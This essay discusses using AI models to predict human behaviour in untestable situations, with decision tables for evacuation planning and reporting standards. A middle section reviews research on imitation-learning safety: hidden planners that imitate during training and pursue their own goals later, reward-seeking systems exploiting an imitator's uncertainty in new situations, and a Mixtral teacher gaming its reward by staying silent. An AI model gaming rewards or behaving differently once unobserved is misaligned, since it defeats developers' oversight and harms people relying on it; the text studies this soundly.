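A model that helps researchers choose which study to run can do only limited harm, because the study then tests the prediction on people. If the model wrongly recommends a treatment, the researchers lose the cost of one experiment. If it wrongly predicts that a treatment will do nothing, the error is harder to notice because nobody runs the study. To catch some of these errors, a laboratory with money for ten studies could run eight that the model recommends and two drawn at random from those it rejected.

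Hullman suggests a use that depends even less on accuracy, which is to ask the model to challenge researchers' expectations rather than to predict what is likely. An evacuation planner could ask for twenty ways an evacuation might fail. If one is that parents will drive towards the fire to reach a school, the planner can look at the road map and decide whether to prepare for it. This answer is useful even if the model cannot accurately predict how many parents would do so.

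Planning an evacuation around a predicted number is riskier, but officials can keep vehicles in reserve and change the plan once they see what residents are doing.

The most dangerous use of a prediction that cannot be checked is to justify a policy that people would otherwise reject. Suppose a chemical company wants to remove its warning sirens and presents a simulation in which nearby residents leave promptly after a phone alert. The company saves money if the regulator believes the simulation, but residents will suffer if it is wrong, and the error may not appear until there is a leak. The company could have tried twenty combinations of model and prompt and presented the most favourable result. A regulator should ask for the results of every combination the company tried, and should require an unannounced drill with the residents before allowing the sirens to be removed.

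### How many buses to send

The best decision can depend on how likely the prediction is to be right. Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town and a model predicts that nearly all residents will leave in their own cars. If the prediction is wrong and officials send no buses, there will be deaths and injuries, which the officials value at $20 million. A full fleet of buses costs $2 million and would prevent all the harm. A small fleet costs $0.5 million and would prevent 60% of it, leaving $8 million of harm.

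If p is the chance that the prediction is right, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

no buses: 20 × (1 − p)

small fleet: 0.5 + 8 × (1 − p)

full fleet: 2

| Chance that the prediction is right | No buses | Small fleet | Full fleet | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | $0.40m | $0.66m | $2m | No buses |
| 90% | $2.00m | $1.30m | $2m | Small fleet |
| 70% | $6.00m | $2.90m | $2m | Full fleet |

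Sending no buses is best if p is above about 96%, and sending the full fleet is best if p is below about 81%. The officials are unlikely to know p that precisely. Even if the predictions had been correct in all five earlier disasters, the range for p would still be 48% to 100%, and each of the three choices is best somewhere in that range.

The model can still be worth using. Suppose the officials would have sent the full fleet without it. If p is 90% and they know this, they send the small fleet instead and save $0.7 million on average. But if they believe p is 98% when it is 70%, they send no buses, and their expected cost rises from $2 million to $6 million. This $4 million increase from trusting the model too much is nearly six times the saving in the first case.

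Officials need much less evidence to act on a warning than on a reassurance. If the model had predicted that many residents have no car, sending the full fleet would have the lowest expected loss as long as the warning had more than about a 19% chance of being right, because leaving people behind is so much worse than sending buses nobody uses. Officials might therefore reasonably add a precaution because of an unchecked prediction, but refuse to drop one because of another unchecked prediction from the same model.

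### Whether an imitator would act as people do

Some AI safety researchers use how people behave to predict what an AI system would do. They argue that a system trained to imitate people should do what a person would do, even in a situation no person has faced.

Predicting what people would do is a different task from imitating them. A forecaster can predict that 65% of people would obey an order to give dangerous shocks without giving any itself. An accurate imitator put in the participant's place would give the shocks in 65% of runs. If the imitator had access to real equipment, its errors would be wrong actions rather than wrong numbers. Good predictions of human behaviour are therefore evidence about how an AI system will behave only if the system does what it predicts people would do. Assistant models often don't, because post-training moves them away from imitation.

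The argument is strongest for a system that only imitates people. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator is unlikely to do.

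Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections. David Krueger objects that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a system might learn that rule instead. They reply that the training data distinguish the two, because no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world. Another objection is that a system might contain a hidden planner that imitates people during training and pursues its own goals later. They reply that such a planner would contribute nothing to the imitation, so training would tend to remove it gradually or use the same parts of the network for something more useful. They accept that this second argument is not conclusive.

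The weak point is predicting what people would do with powers that nobody has had. In a discussion of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objects that people may have failed to take over the world only because they couldn't. If so, history provides no data on what someone able to take over would do, which is the same problem as with a forbidden experiment. Another participant replies that most people stop wanting more power at some point and that a good imitator would too. The first reader doubts this, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without other people's broad consent.

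A third reader notes that some people do want mass death. An imitator of the whole population would sometimes act like them, and developers can run a system far more often than any one person acts. If one person in 100,000 would misuse a dangerous power, and a faithful imitator had the opportunity ten million times, it would do so about 100 times. Developers could reduce this number by choosing whom the system imitates, but they would still need to know how those people behave with such power.

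### What an imitator does when it is unsure

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raise a formal objection to relying on imitation as a safeguard. Post-training commonly rewards a system while penalising it for straying too far from the base model, which is the imitator here. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

ln (new system's probability of an action / imitator's probability of that action)

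over the actions the new system takes. The penalty keeps the system close to the imitator, but what the developers want is for it to stay close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a 1% chance because it has too little data to rule it out. A system that takes the action 1% of the time matches the imitator perfectly and pays no penalty. Its divergence from people is infinite, because their probability is zero.

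An imitator has most reason to be unsure in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts people well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. If the second program needs 20 extra bits of instructions, it gets at least 1/2²⁰ of the first one's weight, or about one part in a million. More human data from before the event cannot change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. Similarly, the steady and threshold models make identical predictions up to severity level 6, so human data up to that level cannot distinguish them.

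At one part in a million, an imitator acting alone would follow the plan very rarely, but a system that seeks reward can follow it every time. The total penalty is then at most about ln(2²⁰), or 14, however long the system continues, because the switch is penalised only once. The real number of bits depends on how simply a program can describe the goal, the event and one further quantity. More training data gives some protection by making the remaining new events more complicated to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extremely slowly.

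They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model with published weights. They trained a system to play a teacher, with a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator, and the teacher was penalised for departing from the imitator's behaviour. With the total penalty limited to 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned the teacher half the maximum reward each time. Most of the penalty came at the start, because silence was then the likely continuation and added little to the total.

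With a limit of 10, the teacher was silent less consistently. That limit corresponds to behaviour that the imitator assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000 (1 in e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers respond with repeated silence in even that many real conversations. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral over the system with the limit of 20 in 88.7% of cases.

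The experiment shows that training for reward can pull a system towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Nothing dangerous happened, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to test the theory fully. The ideal imitator is also impossible to build. The result does not contradict Cohen and Hutter's safety argument, which concerns systems that only imitate. But Cohen and colleagues describe all leading language models as reward-seeking systems tied to an imitator, so that argument does not directly cover the assistants people use.

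An imitator's uncertainty also matters to researchers who only want to predict people. If the model gives a 5% chance that a participant would attack the experimenter, that could mean that 5% of people would do so, or that the model has too little information to rule out an attack. In a familiar setting, researchers could use human data to tell which reading is right.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps every explanation that still has enough weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Whatever probability is left over becomes the chance that it asks a person. Suppose it keeps only the steady and threshold models of obedience:

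| | Steady model | Threshold model | Imitator that asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5: obey | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Level 5: refuse | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 5: ask a person | – | – | 0% |
| Level 7: obey | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Level 7: refuse | 40% | 95% | 40% |
| Level 7: ask a person | – | – | 55% |

If the true explanation is among those it keeps, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so the penalty works as intended. It also asks for help less often over time. However, nobody has found a practical way to build it for large models. A researcher could borrow the idea by declining to give a percentage wherever plausible models disagree this much, but where the experiment is forbidden, the researcher could not ask a person to resolve the disagreement.

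In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objects that staying close to human behaviour works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people cannot. Another suggests that if developers can judge what deserves a reward in a new situation, they can probably also judge what normal behaviour would be. Someone disagrees, replying that people can recognise a cure for malaria as good without knowing which steps a normal person would take to find it. Human behaviour becomes a poorer guide to how a system will behave as the system's usefulness depends more on doing what no person could do.

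### What a report of the prediction should state

A reader can judge an unchecked prediction only if the researchers describe the evidence behind it. Take the hypothetical series of safe electric shocks, in which an ethics board approved three levels of pain and forbade the fourth. A report of the forecast for level 4 could include the following, where the range across models is invented:

| What to state | Example |
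|---|---|
| Prediction | About 35% of people would obey at level 4. The model's uncorrected figure was 40%. |
| Nearest tested condition | Level 3, where 62% of 500 people obeyed and the model predicted 69%. |
| Most important difference | At level 4, participants may stop believing that somebody has checked the shocks for safety. |
| Leakage | The researchers recorded the predictions before testing anyone, but the training text includes accounts of Milgram's experiments. |
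| Range across models | Six models, corrected in the same way, gave 22% to 48%. |
| Result that would refute it | Fewer than 40% or more than 58% obey at a newly approved level halfway between 3 and 4. |

Models share many of their errors, so the true rate may lie outside the range of their predictions. The researchers should report every model and prompt they tried, so that readers can see whether they selected a convenient answer. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both the average of simulated answers and how much they vary, and claiming only broad patterns in group behaviour when the answers vary too little. They also warn against presenting a match with past events as a successful prediction.

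Other researchers should be able to repeat the simulation. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, notes that companies change commercial models without telling users, and recommends open models with clear documentation. Researchers who must use a commercial model should at least record the version, the date, the full prompts and every answer.

Somebody must be able to obtain the result that would refute the prediction. In the example, obedience halfway between levels 3 and 4 should be about 49% if it falls steadily from 62% to 35%. A result close to that would support the prediction without proving it, because obedience could still collapse just below level 4. A result of 30% would be a good reason to withdraw the prediction. If researchers can't name a result they could obtain that would make them withdraw a prediction, they should call it a hypothesis, and nobody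 should use its percentage to decide how much danger other people may face.
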